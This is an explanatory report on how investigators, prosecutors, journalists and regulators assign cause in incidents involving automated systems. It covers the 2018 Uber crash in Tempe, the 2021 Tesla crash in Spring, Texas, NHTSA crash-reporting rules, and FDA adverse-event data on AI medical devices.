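Uber's braking rules made things worse. Uber defined an emergency as a situation where avoiding a collision would require braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or increasing the braking faster than a set limit. In an emergency the software withheld braking for one second, a pause Uber called "action suppression". This gave the system time to check the hazard and the safety driver time to take over, but the system did not alert the driver when the pause began. Uber said it was worried that false alarms would cause unnecessary violent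 manoeuvres.

The car travelled about 60 feet during that second. By then, braking within Uber's limit could not have prevented the collision, and the software was not designed to brake hard just to soften an impact. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds later.

The Volvo also had factory-fitted collision warning and emergency braking that could detect pedestrians, but both switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. According to Uber and Volvo, the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way to rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. The car's emergency braking avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result, and its simulation assumed ideal sensors. But Thatcham Research,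 a British testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with a dummy, and a standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

Vasquez's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. Video from inside the car shows that she was looking down towards where she had put the phone for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. She told investigators that the phone was in her purse and that she had been using the tablet on which safety drivers recorded unusual events. The tablet's data show that she had not touched it for 19 minutes.

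Vasquez told police that Herzberg "came out of nowhere", according to KTNV's *Backup driver in self-driving Uber that killed woman pleads guilty*. Herzberg appears in the dashboard video only about two seconds before impact, but the camera made the road look darker than it was. Four nights later, police drove the same car towards an officer who wore dark clothes and held a bicycle, and the driver could see her from 637 feet. The driver was going at 5 mph and knew to look for someone, which made the officer easier to spot. The NTSB estimated more cautiously, allowing for the bend in the road, that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and respond in time.

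### How the NTSB gets from facts to a probable cause

The NTSB's *The Investigative Process* describes an investigation as fact-gathering, then analysis, then a report and safety recommendations, usually over 12 to 24 months. The agency has about 400 employees, so it appoints outside organisations with useful expertise as "parties" to help gather facts. The rules in the NTSB's *The Party System* bar parties from sending lawyers. Parties check the factual reports for accuracy but take no part in the analysis, though they may submit their own proposed causes, which go on the public record.

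In the Tempe case, the parties were Uber, two Volvo companies and Arizona's transport department, all of which had something to lose. Investigators checked Uber's figures for the car's movements against Volvo's recorders, and the two agreed. The recorders did not record how Uber's software classified Herzberg, so that part of the timeline relies on Uber's data.

The NTSB's board members decide the cause of a major accident at a public meeting. After a hearing in May 2026 on the crash of UPS flight 2976, the NTSB (2026) told survivors and bereaved families that its staff would go into "analysis mode" and later present the board with a report containing the analysis, the probable cause and the recommendations.

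Probable cause is the NTSB's formal finding of what brought an accident about. A contributing factor is a condition that made the accident likelier or worse without being its main cause. On Tempe the board voted 3-0, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019). The probable cause was "the failure of the vehicle operator to monitor the driving environment" and the automated system, because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. The NTSB listed five contributing factors:

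- Uber's inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks
- Uber's ineffective oversight of its safety drivers
- Uber's lack of adequate ways to deal with automation complacency, which is poor monitoring of an automated system, typically because it rarely fails
- Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs
- the Arizona transport department's insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing

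It attributed the three failings at Uber to an inadequate safety culture.

The report includes the software's failure to recognise a person crossing the road only among its 19 findings, not in the probable cause or the contributing factors. One finding was that Uber had failed to manage the risk from this limitation. Someone who reads only the formal statement of cause could think the car had worked properly.

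The NTSB does not assign blame or legal liability. The U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation* bars the use of any part of an NTSB accident report as evidence in a civil action for damages over the accident. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 835.2 Definitions* (2011) defines that report as the one containing the board's determinations, including probable cause. The rule lets the NTSB name a cause without deciding who pays damages, but it covers only civil suits for damages and does not mention criminal cases.

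### Why the safety driver came first

The NTSB does not explicitly justify its ordering, but its analysis supports a reasonable argument for it. The car was a prototype that everyone expected to make mistakes, and Uber's main protection against them was the person in the driver's seat. On this view, the misclassification was a known hazard of testing, and Herzberg died because the safeguard against it was missing. Bruce Landsberg, the board's vice chairman, wrote in a separate statement that automation "played a significant part", but that humans could have prevented the crash.

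The but-for test supports this, because an attentive driver would probably have avoided the collision or reduced its force. The replacement comparison does too, if "a competent person" means someone watching the road. Vasquez also did more than lose focus, since Uber prohibited phone use and her show began streaming before the car reached a public road.

But other causes pass the but-for test too. Uber simulated the crash with its September 2018 software and reported that the new version would have recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. Uber was testing its own fix, but if the result is right, the old software was as necessary to her death as Vasquez's phone use. Switching off Volvo's emergency braking was probably necessary too. The but-for test therefore cannot explain why the investigators put Vasquez first.

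The NTSB also gave reasons to look beyond Vasquez. It concluded that people are "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures, and that the better a system works, the more complacent its operator is likely to become. Vasquez had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. The NTSB called her distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". If it was typical, the substitution test used in British hospitals would direct attention to her employer.

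Uber had reason to expect the problem. In the 11 months to February 2018, it caught 18 safety drivers breaking its phone rule, even though it seldom checked the videos from inside its cars. In autumn 2017, it had cut the number of people in each car from two to one, which allowed it to run more cars. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed footage of Vasquez before the crash, and Uber had rewarded her for her performance in the last quarter of 2017. Landsberg applied the term "automation complacency" to Uber's managers as well, because they had dropped the second person when testing seemed to be going well.

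Green, in *Death By Uber 4*, agrees with the NTSB that repeated routine trips inevitably make a driver less vigilant, and finds it inexplicable that the agency then named the driver as the probable cause. He also objects to the term "automation complacency" because it places the fault in the person's mind. RAND's *Safety in the Skies*, a study of the NTSB's aviation investigations, had recommended "a more expansive statement of causation". Some safety researchers reject the search for a main cause.

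Green's objection applies more strongly to a lapse of attention than to a decision to stream a television show. The NTSB's report does not clearly separate the two. It calls one 26.5-second look down, earlier in the trip, a clear example of deliberate distraction, but it also attributes Vasquez's distraction to complacency. The 18 violations suggest that other safety drivers made similar choices, though they don't show how common this was. Even if Vasquez's choice was unusual, Uber already had cameras that could have revealed it.

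The order in which the NTSB listed the causes is a poor guide to its priorities. None of its six recommendations was addressed to safety drivers. Two went to the federal road-safety regulator (NHTSA), two to Arizona, one to an association of state vehicle officials and one to Uber. They called for better safety plans, official review of those plans and a proper safety management system at Uber. IndustryWeek's *Uber Self-Driving Car Unit’s Safety Culture Slammed by NTSB* (2019) reported that Robert Sumwalt, the board's chairman, opened the meeting on probable cause by describing the actions of both the driving system and its operator as "symptoms of a deeper problem".

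### The company and the safety driver before the law

Prosecutors had to decide whether a particular company or person had committed a crime. Tempe is in Maricopa County, whose prosecutors had previously joined Uber in a public safety campaign, so they referred the case to Yavapai County to avoid a conflict of interest (Jones Day, 2019). In a letter of 4 March 2019, the Yavapai County Attorney, Polk (2019), stated that her office had reviewed the evidence only to decide whether to bring charges. She found "no basis for criminal liability" on Uber's part, and her office did not explain why.

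Polk returned the case to Maricopa County for further review because clearing Uber had removed the conflict of interest. She also recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat "would or should have seen", according to Smart Cities Dive. The NTSB examined that question too, along with why Vasquez was not looking and what Uber could have done about it. Its report came out eight months after Polk's letter, so she decided without its published findings on Uber's safety culture. They might not have changed her decision, since poor safety management is not necessarily a crime.

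In August 2020 Maricopa County charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, which carried a minimum of a year in prison. She pleaded not guilty. The county attorney, Allister Adel, called distracted driving "an issue of great importance in our community" in a press release quoted in KTAR's *Woman indicted in Tempe self-driving Uber accident that killed pedestrian*. Adel treated Vasquez much like any motorist with a phone, although her job was to supervise a car that drove itself.

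Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment on 28 July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation, according to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023). Under the plea agreement, the felony could become a misdemeanour if she completed probation. Uber had quickly settled with Herzberg's family, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, which also questions whether anyone in Vasquez's position can reasonably be expected to respond instantly.

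The phone was central to both inquiries. The NTSB, which wanted to prevent another crash, asked why Uber had not noticed what its safety drivers were doing, while the prosecutors, who had to decide whom to punish, treated the phone as evidence that Vasquez had been negligent. The outcome fits the theory that human operators take the blame for automated systems, though it does not prove that Vasquez was blameless or that Uber had committed a crime.

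The two purposes were hard to separate in public. When Maricopa County announced the charge, an Associated Press story carried by CKOM contrasted Vasquez's denial that she had used her phone with the NTSB's conclusion about her. Many readers would take an official "probable cause" as a verdict, regardless of the legal rules on its use in court. Trade publications covering the NTSB's decision put more emphasis on the company's role. ISHN's *NTSB report on deadly automated vehicle crash slams Uber for safety lack* called Uber's safety culture the "major culprit" and Vasquez's inattention only the "immediate cause".

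### Automated driving after Tempe

The Tempe finding resembled earlier ones about cars with driver-assistance systems, which need constant human supervision. The NTSB included the driver's inattention and overreliance on automation in the probable cause of crashes in Williston, Florida, in 2016 and Culver City, California, in 2018. Uber, by contrast, intended its system to drive by itself on mapped routes, but at the time the system still depended on a person to catch its mistakes.

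After the Tempe crash, the NTSB wanted the regulator, NHTSA, to require a safety self-assessment from every developer testing on public roads and to evaluate each one. Only 16 companies had submitted one voluntarily, while 62 had permits to test in California alone. In a December 2019 letter, the NTSB (2019) asked NHTSA to respond within 90 days. The NTSB criticized how companies tested automated cars but supported the technology itself. In Senate testimony about the crash, it linked the large majority of the 36,560 road deaths in 2018 to human error and said that automated vehicles and collision-avoidance systems could significantly reduce the toll.

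The NTSB has an open inquiry into how Waymo's driverless cars behave around school buses in Austin, Texas. Because nobody is in the driver's seat, the agency cannot name an inattentive safety driver as the probable cause.

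## The Tesla crash in Spring, Texas, 2021: early reports of a car with no driver

On the evening of 17 April 2021, a Tesla Model S left a residential road in Spring, a suburb of Houston, Texas, hit a tree and caught fire. William Varner, the car's 59-year-old owner, and a 69-year-old friend died. One body was in the front passenger seat and the other was in the back, and police thought the car had crashed with nobody in the driver's seat.

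Within two days, news outlets reported that a driverless Tesla had killed two men. Almost two years later, the NTSB concluded that Varner had been driving drunk at up to 67 mph.

### From an empty seat to Autopilot

The claim that nobody was driving came from Mark Herman, the constable whose deputies were investigating. He sounded more certain in some reports than in others. Associated Press' *In fatal Tesla crash, ‘no one’ was driving, investigators say* (2021) quotes him as saying investigators felt "very confident just with the positioning of the bodies". In Associated Press' *U.S. sends team to probe fatal Tesla crash with no driver* (2021), investigators were "100% sure". He also told the Wall Street Journal that the preliminary investigation was "not complete yet", a remark that The Dallas Express later reprinted.

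A relative's account seemed to support him. *‘No one was driving the car’* (2021), published on Click2Houston, the website of the local station KPRC, reported a brother-in-law's suggestion that the owner had backed out of the driveway and then "may have hopped in the back seat". The same story put the crash at 11:25 pm, more than two hours after the time the NTSB established.

Autopilot is a driver-assistance system that steers and controls speed, but the driver has to keep watching the road. Anyone who concluded from the position of the bodies that Autopilot was driving had to assume that neither man had moved after the impact, and that if no person was driving, Tesla's software must have been. Herman came close to making the second assumption when he told KPRC he believed no human had been driving.

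Several outlets went further. KPRC's photo captions called the car a "self-driving Tesla", and International Business Times' *2 Dead After Self-Driving Tesla Crashes Into Tree, Bursts Into Flames* made the car the subject of the headline. A British headline, *Two dead in Tesla crash linked to Autopilot semi-autonomous system*, named the software. The Daily Wire's *Tesla With No Driver At The Wheel Crashes, Kills 2 Men* said the car was "on autopilot" and attributed this to Texas police, but the officer it quoted said only that the driver's seat was empty. Deputies may have said more than the stories quoted.

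The Associated Press was more careful, reporting that it was unclear whether the driver-assistance system had been on. It added that federal officials were investigating other Tesla crashes that might have involved Autopilot, and that the NTSB had criticised the system's design for letting drivers stop paying attention. This background gave reporters a good reason to ask whether Autopilot was involved, but it also encouraged readers to assume that it was.

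Tesla did not immediately respond to the AP. On Monday 19 April its chief executive, Elon Musk, tweeted that the data logs recovered so far showed Autopilot had not been enabled. He added that the owner had not bought the more advanced Full Self-Driving package, and that standard Autopilot needed lane lines, which the street lacked. Reporters had to weigh this against the account of a constable who had seen the wreck but had no data. Tesla had a strong interest in how the crash was explained, and reporters could not check its logs, although they could check whether the street had lane lines.

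### The evidence that Varner was driving

In its preliminary report of 10 May 2021, the NTSB (2021) said that Varner's home security camera had recorded him getting into the driver's seat and his friend into the front passenger seat. The car then accelerated out of view. It travelled about 550 feet before leaving the road, so Varner would have had very little time to climb into the back.

The investigators also tested a similar car on the street. Autopilot combines Traffic Aware Cruise Control, which manages speed, with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. NTSB's *Preliminary Report* states that the cruise control would switch on there but Autosteer would not. The final report attributed this to the missing lane markings. The test supported Musk's point about Autopilot, but did not rule out that the car was using cruise control with nobody at the wheel.

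The fire had destroyed the car's main data storage device and damaged the module that records speed, seat belts and airbags. Investigators sent the module and the bent steering wheel to NTSB laboratories. On 21 October the NTSB (2021) announced that both front seats were occupied when the car crashed and that an impact had damaged the wheel. The recovered data showed that both men had buckled their seat belts and that the driver had pressed the accelerator as far as 98.8 per cent, according to CleanTechnica's *NTSB Found That “Driverless” Tesla Crash Wasn’t So Driverless After All* (2021).

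The NTSB's final report, released on 8 February 2023, also ruled out cruise control. Electrek's *Tesla is cleared in highly publicized fatal crash* quotes the reasoning that cruise control would not go faster than about 30 mph on that road and accelerated more gently than the recorder showed Varner's car accelerating. The car had sped up from 39 to 67 mph just before the crash, according to Engadget's *NTSB*.

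The NTSB also concluded that Varner had probably been in the driver's seat when the car crashed and moved to the back afterwards, which would explain the empty seat (Krisher, 2023, *Deadly Texas Tesla crash mystery solved*, AP). Smoke inhalation was among the causes of his death, which suggests that he survived the impact. The NTSB could not determine whether the doors would still open by hand after the car lost power, so he may have been looking for a way out.

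Varner's blood-alcohol level was 0.151 grams per decilitre, nearly twice the Texas limit of 0.08, and he had taken two sedating antihistamines. The NTSB's *Electric Vehicle Run-off-Road Crash and Postcrash Fire* gives the probable cause as "the driver's excessive speed and failure to control his car", due to the alcohol and the antihistamines. Its lessons concern drink-driving, speeding and battery fires.

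Some of the evidence came from Tesla. Shepardson and Jin's *U.S. probe finds no evidence of Tesla Autopilot use* quotes the NTSB's statement that data showed no use of Autopilot while Varner owned the car, up to the last transmission on the day of the crash. That transmission may have come before the crash. But the home video, the road tests, the steering wheel and the crash recorder all support the same conclusion without relying on Tesla's logs.

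The but-for test is therefore unnecessary here, because there is no sign that an AI system was involved at all.

### The correction and the database entry

The AP and Reuters both reported the NTSB's final findings, so news outlets around the world had access to the correction. But it came 22 months after the first stories, and it is hard to tell how many readers of those stories saw it.

The AI Incident Database lists the crash as *Incident 337*, with the title "Tesla Model S on ACC Crashed into Tree in Texas, Killing Two People". ACC is adaptive cruise control, which the NTSB found was not on. The entry includes nine news reports, all from 2021. None covers the NTSB's findings, though several include Tesla's denials. The entry includes only the stories that people submitted, so they do not measure the coverage as a whole.

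The crash has a machine-generated label of "overreliance and unsafe use", with a human listed as the main cause. A human did cause the crash, but Varner was not relying on an AI system, so the record seems to qualify for reclassification or removal under the database's current guide.

Some later stories overcorrected. Electrek called Tesla "fully vindicated", and The Dallas Express reported that the company had been "cleared of liability", though the NTSB has no power to decide liability. Autopilot was off when the car crashed, so the crash is not evidence of how safe Autopilot is when it is on.

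### What newsroom guidance covers

On the first day of a story, reporters usually cannot verify the cause, so they decide whom to quote. The New York Times' *2 Killed in Driverless Tesla Car Crash, Officials Say* (2021) attributes its claim to officials, so the headline remains an accurate report of their opinion even though they were wrong. But "driverless" could mean either that nobody was driving or that the car was built to drive itself, and the officials had grounds only for the first.

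Before the crash, the AP had advised writers not to use "driverless" unless there is no human backup driver, and to call cars with driver-assistance systems "partially automated". The Truth About Cars' *The Great Self-driving Revolution Gets a Language Check* (2020) quotes this guidance and also points out that no autonomous vehicles were on sale to the public. By that standard, "self-driving Tesla" was wrong regardless of where the two men were sitting.

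The AP has since added broader guidance on AI. According to Meir's *AI guidance, terms added to AP Stylebook*, it advises writers to avoid language that gives AI systems human characteristics and to remember that the people who build them have their own biases and aims. Talking Biz News reports that the latest edition also advises writers who use the term "AI agent" to explain what the technology is used for.

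Tech Policy Press' *Choosing Our Words Carefully* describes stricter principles that the site has more or less tried to follow. Writers should be specific about the technology, name the companies responsible for it, and point out where corporate or government secrecy limits what anyone can know. They should also attribute agency to the people who build and use a technology, "never to the technology itself".

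This would rule out a headline such as "Self-driving Tesla crashes into tree". But a reporter would still have to decide which person to name, and naming the wrong one is also a misattribution. A reporter in April 2021 could not have used any of this advice to decide whether to believe the constable or Musk. A headline such as "Two die in Tesla crash; police say driver's seat was empty" would have avoided the problem because it included only what the police had seen.

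A more recent crash shows how evidence can shape what a report names as the cause. On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 ran into a house in Katy, Texas, and killed Martha Avila, who was 76. Her family said the driver had told police he had engaged Autopilot. The OECD monitor's *Tesla Autopilot Crash Kills Woman in Texas Home* (2026) described her death as "directly linked to the vehicle operating under Autopilot".

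The NTSB published its preliminary findings on 15 July. According to *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (NTSB, 2026), the driver had engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a more capable Tesla system that still requires an attentive driver. He then overrode it by pressing the accelerator all the way down, and the car was travelling at more than 70 mph when it crashed. The Reuters headline, *Tesla driver accelerated into house in fatal Texas crash, NTSB says* (Shepardson, 2026), made the driver the subject, and the story noted that the findings supported Tesla's account.

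This headline is based on data recovered from the car, so it is much better supported than the early ones about Spring. It doesn't explain why the driver pressed the accelerator, and the NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. ABC13 Houston's *Tesla driver manually overrode FSD, reached speeds of more than 70 mph* (2026) notes that Avila's family has sued both Tesla and the driver. Pressing the accelerator does not necessarily make the driver solely responsible in law, since the jury in the Benavides case held Tesla partly responsible for a crash in which the driver had pressed it.

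### The federal test: was the system engaged?

The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, collects reports of crashes without deciding what caused them. Its Standing General Order, first issued in June 2021, ten weeks after the Spring crash, requires named companies to report certain crashes if an automated system was engaged shortly beforehand. The current version, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025 and runs for three years from its issue that April.

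The order covers two kinds of system. "Level 2" systems, such as Autopilot, can steer and control speed at the same time while the driver supervises. Automated driving systems, at Levels 3 to 5, are meant to do all the driving, at least in some conditions. The order applies if either kind of system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended. The company's obligations then depend on the outcome of the crash.

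| Outcome of the crash | Level 2 | Levels 3 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user struck | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| A vehicle towed away | No report for this alone | Report within five days |
| Property damage above $1,000, or less in some cases | No report for this alone | Report by the middle of the following month |

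The 2025 amendment gave companies longer to report the most serious crashes, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*. It also ended most duplicate reports, as well as routine updates when a company has nothing new to add.

The 30-second window prevents a company from leaving out a crash because its system switched off just before impact. The definition of "engaged" also includes unsuccessful attempts to turn the system on. This matters on a street like the one in Spring, where a driver might try to start Autopilot, not notice that it had failed to turn on, and stop watching the road. Confusion about whether the system was on could then cause a crash even though it never controlled the car.

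Meeting the test does not show that the system caused the crash. The Katy crash appears to meet it, although the driver had overridden the system. A crash in which another driver rear-ends an automated car waiting at a red light would also meet it. The test can also miss relevant crashes. Cruise control alone is a Level 1 system because it does not steer, so the order would probably not have required a report even if the title of Incident 337 were correct.

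Reports may also contain errors, because a company must act on notice of a crash even if it hasn't verified the facts, and media reports count as notice. If the order had been in force in April 2021, the stories about a Tesla on Autopilot might have obliged Tesla to report a crash in which Autopilot was off. Companies must update a serious-crash report if they learn something materially new about whether the system was engaged, so such a mistake can be corrected in the federal record.

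The public version can leave out the details most useful for finding a cause. Companies may ask NHTSA to keep confidential the version of the system, whether the car was in conditions the system was designed for, and the written account of what happened.

Comparisons between companies are also unreliable. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that some cars send detailed data to their maker almost immediately, while other manufacturers may not hear of a crash unless the owner contacts them. A company with better data may therefore report more crashes because it knows about more of them. Companies also don't have to report how many vehicles they have on the road or how far they travel, so crash rates can't be calculated from the number of reports alone.

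## Medical devices with AI: faults in the data and errors in use

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects reports about medical devices much as NHTSA collects reports about crashes, and publishes them in its Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) database. MAUDE holds more than a thousand reports about devices with AI, enough for researchers to count causes as well as debate individual cases.

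### Who reports, and what the form asks

Manufacturers, importers and "user facilities" such as hospitals and nursing homes must report certain events. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) explains that a manufacturer must report a death, a serious injury, or a malfunction that would be likely to cause either if it happened again. The manufacturer usually has 30 days to report, or five if it must act to prevent serious harm to the public. Patients and clinicians can also report voluntarily.

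User error can contribute to a reportable event, so a report does not show that the device failed. An older edition of the reporting form (FDA, 2003) stated that filing it was not an admission that the product or the staff had caused the event. According to FDA instructions (2025), private litigants may not use a report that the law required a hospital to file, unless the hospital knew it contained false information.

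The information required under eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, what information must I submit* includes the patient's age and weight, the brand and model number, what happened, and whether a professional or a patient was operating the device. The rule doesn't specifically require manufacturers to report whether the device uses AI, which version of the algorithm was running or what data it received, though they may put these details in their written description. The version can matter a great deal, because two reports about the same product may concern different software. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) cites an analysis in which 44.9 per cent of FDA-approved radiology AI devices had received software updates.

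The federal rules in the eCFR also require the manufacturer to investigate each event and evaluate its cause. FDA's *How to Code an MDR Adverse Event Report* lists seven types of code for manufacturers to fill in, three of which describe the investigation, its findings and its conclusion. Hospitals and importers fill in only the other four. The recorded cause therefore usually comes from the manufacturer, which has a stake in the answer.

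The codes rarely identify AI specifically. None of the 100 most common device problems listed for June to October 2026 by openFDA, the agency's data service, refers to AI or an algorithm. The closest is "Computer Software Problem", which was used 10,231 times. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren and Caiani, 2026) uses an international scheme in which one top-level category covers both ordinary programs and AI systems.

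Researchers also have to work out which reports concern AI. Ong, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases*, found that most regulators' databases do not tag devices as AI-enabled. The FDA keeps a separate list of AI-enabled devices, but its threshold for inclusion is unclear, and the team doubted whether some of the devices belonged on it. The language-processing software they tried was not accurate enough to screen adverse-event reports, so they did much of the work by hand.

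### An early count of causes

*More than algorithms* (Lyell et al., 2023) was the first systematic analysis of what went wrong with machine-learning devices in real use. Lyell and colleagues searched MAUDE for 508 devices that earlier lists described as using AI, then looked for evidence of machine learning in FDA documents and marketing material. This left 266 reports about 25 devices, from January 2015 to October 2021. Manufacturers filed 241 of the reports.

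Two researchers classified each report independently and then agreed on a label, with a third to help settle disagreements. They first separated problems with the device from problems with its use. They then gave each report one category, based on the root cause the reporter identified or the most significant factor leading to the event.

| Where the problem lay | Reports | Share of 266 |
|---|---|---|
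| The device captured no data | 203 | 76% |
| The device captured faulty data | 15 | 6% |
| Processing inside the device (25 were algorithm errors) | 28 | 11% |
| The user made an error in settings, calibration or positioning | 11 | 4% |
| The user relied on the device in a way its instructions ruled out | 7 | 3% |
| The device froze while displaying images | 1 | Under 1% |

(The published categories add up to 265.) The first two rows give the study's best-known result, that 82 per cent of the events involved data input. That figure can easily mislead, because in most of the 203 cases a machine had broken down, for example by overheating, moving unexpectedly or stopping in the middle of a scan, and the algorithm had no image to analyse. A single model of mammography machine accounted for 184 of the 266 reports. Only 15 reports described faulty data reaching the device, fewer than the 25 that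 described algorithm errors.

Use problems made up only 7 per cent of the reports, but they were 4.2 times as likely as device problems to involve harm (95 per cent confidence interval 2.5 to 7). Patients came to harm in 10 of the 18 reports of use problems (56 per cent) and in 33 of the 248 reports of device problems (13 per cent).

That ratio probably overstates the danger of use errors relative to device faults. Manufacturers must report some malfunctions even if nobody was hurt, but a harmless mistake with a working device would usually go unreported. The use errors in MAUDE are therefore more likely to be harmful ones. Device problems also account for most of the harm in absolute terms, although more than half of the harm reports concerned extra exposure to X-rays, often because staff had to repeat a scan.

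Five of the use problems involved people who had heart attacks while a home electrocardiogram device reported a normal heart rhythm. The device could detect irregular rhythms but not heart attacks, as stated on its label. One user put off going to hospital and later learned a major artery had been completely blocked. The manufacturer called these events use errors. Lyell and colleagues replied, in effect, that someone with alarming symptoms may not remember the difference between an irregular rhythm and a heart attack. The device's output may have been correct every time, as in the case of the hospital that used a bed-forecasting tool to decide whom a doctor should see first.

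In another case, someone planning radiotherapy from home during the pandemic, on a laptop with a small screen, accidentally clicked a function that moved the treatment target. The reviewers who approved the plan did not notice, and the first dose went to the wrong place. The report mentioned no adverse consequences. Lyell and colleagues classified this as a use problem, but at least three of the five places where a fault can lie seem relevant: the operator's click, the software that let one click move the target, and the organisation's review.

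### What newer studies add

Later studies cover many more devices. Babic and colleagues linked 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 to a set of 823 AI devices. In 2025, *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* counted 489 events among 691 devices, of which 458 were malfunctions, 30 were injuries and one was a death. Only 36 of the devices had any reports. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* has the largest count, with at least 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 about products on the FDA's AI list.

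These totals can't show whether AI devices are becoming more dangerous, because the studies chose different devices and nobody knows how often people used them. In Babic and colleagues' data, a system for identifying microbes and a blood glucose monitor account for 594 of the 943 reports, or 63 per cent. Lyell and colleagues excluded blood glucose meters because the approval documents showed no sign of machine learning. Which products have the most reports therefore depends partly on how each team defines an AI device. Babic and colleagues also state that fewer than five devices account for over 98 per cent of the reports. That looks too high, since the four largest product categories in their table add up to 82 per cent.

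None of these newer counts sorts every report by cause as Lyell and colleagues did, but Babic and colleagues found further evidence that use matters. They read the written descriptions and found that many reports coded as malfunctions actually described mistakes by technicians, analysts or users. In one, a customer had put an expired test strip in the glucose monitor.

Ren and Caiani studied recalls of 903 AI devices, using MAUDE reports up to August 2024. Incorrect use, which they recorded for 12 of 31 devices, was associated with a recall rate 3.33 times as high, but the interval runs from 0.97 to 10.71, so the true association could be very large or absent. Recalls and injuries are also different outcomes, so this result does not confirm the earlier ratio of 4.2.

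The newer reports also include disputes in which AI is the main suspected cause. In 2021, Acclarent added machine learning to TruDi, a system that shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. According to Reuters, the FDA received eight reports about the device in roughly the three years before the change and at least 100 since. At least 10 people were reportedly injured between late 2021 and November 2025. Two patients who had strokes are suing and allege that the AI contributed.

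Integra LifeSciences, which now owns Acclarent, told Reuters that the reports "do nothing more than indicate that a TruDi system was in use" when something went wrong. The company has an interest in saying so, as the patients do in blaming the product, but its description of what the reports can prove is close to the FDA's own. The rise in reports justifies an investigation, but it could also reflect more operations with TruDi, other changes to the device or more diligent reporting. Separating these explanations would at least require comparing the number of reports per operation before and after AI was added.

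### Reports that cannot identify the cause

Of the 1,401 reports that Reuters counted, at least 115 (about 8 per cent) mention problems with software, algorithms or programming. The other reports do not rule out an AI fault, because a nurse who sees a wrong reading may not know whether it came from a sensor or a model, and may report only the reading. Sebin and Karaman Sebin conclude that such reports rarely separate the role of the AI from that of hardware, data transfer, workflow and users.

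Basic facts are often missing too. Babic and colleagues found that 32 per cent of reports on AI devices lacked an event date, compared with 21.9 per cent for devices in general, and 30 per cent lacked the reporter's occupation, compared with 12.7 per cent. No report on an AI device gave the location of the event, though that was also missing from 90.1 per cent of reports overall. Manufacturers cannot always fill these gaps. The maker of the glucose monitor wrote that one user had refused to help troubleshoot it.

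Even a complete form can mislead. Both deaths in Babic and colleagues' sample involved users of the glucose monitor, and neither report linked the death to the device. In another case, HeartFlow's software for assessing heart disease gave a patient a negative result that a later scan showed was wrong. The company reported an injury, then investigated and attributed the error to an analyst. Babic and colleagues treat this as a case wrongly attributed to the device, although they had to rely on the company's account. Lyell and colleagues had classified a false negative from the same kind of software as an algorithm error.

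Medtronic responded similarly to at least 16 reports that its AI-assisted heart monitors had missed abnormal rhythms or pauses. It told Reuters that the device had missed only one such event, and that some of the other incidents came from problems displaying data. It had told the FDA that "user confusion" caused some of the incidents. The company may be right, but outsiders cannot check because it declined to explain fully what had happened in each case.

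Some faults in a model cannot appear in any single report. Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that tells a patient there is an 80 per cent chance of disease. If the patient is healthy, the device may still be working properly, because one in five such patients should be healthy. But if it tells 100 patients the same thing and only 30 have the disease, its probabilities are badly wrong. Only someone who compares many predictions with outcomes can discover this. MAUDE is therefore likely to undercount faults in models relative to broken parts, and the 25 algorithm errors in Lyell and colleagues' sample are a poor guide to how often algorithms err.

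*AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026) proposes that hospitals reviewing an AI-related event record the model's approved and actual uses, its exact version and settings, whether the source data were missing or outdated, and whether logs exist. With these details, an investigator could often tell whether the model misread good data or received bad data.

### When the algorithm misreads a bad image

People can disagree about who or what failed even when they have all the facts. For example, a patient might move during a scan and blur the image, and the software might then miss a tumour.

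On one view, this is a data fault. The developer tested the algorithm on readable images and made no promise about others. A radiologist given only the same blurred image might also have missed the tumour, so the replacement comparison may clear the algorithm. The hospital needs to take better images, because retraining the model would not stop patients from moving. Researchers and regulators sort reports in ways that lend this view some support. Lyell and colleagues kept faulty data separate from algorithm errors, and the FDA has a device-problem code for "Poor Quality Image", which reporters used 6,318 times in the months that openFDA covers.

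The opposing view is that the system should have rejected the image. A competent radiologist would ask for another scan rather than report "no tumour" from one too blurred to read. The software gave an ordinary negative result, which hid a visible problem with the image. *Detecting Algorithmic Errors and Patient Harms for AI-Enabled Medical Devices* defines an AI error as any inaccurate output, which would include this one regardless of image quality. Sebin and Karaman Sebin want developers to define how a system handles inputs outside the conditions they validated, including when it should decline to answer. Lyell and colleagues also recommend safeguards against poor-quality data, and criticise manufacturers who dismiss the device's contribution by attributing events to user error.

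A strict image-quality filter would also reject images that the algorithm could have read correctly, so some patients would wait longer or receive more radiation from a second scan. A developer might reasonably accept slightly blurred images if doctors know about the risk.

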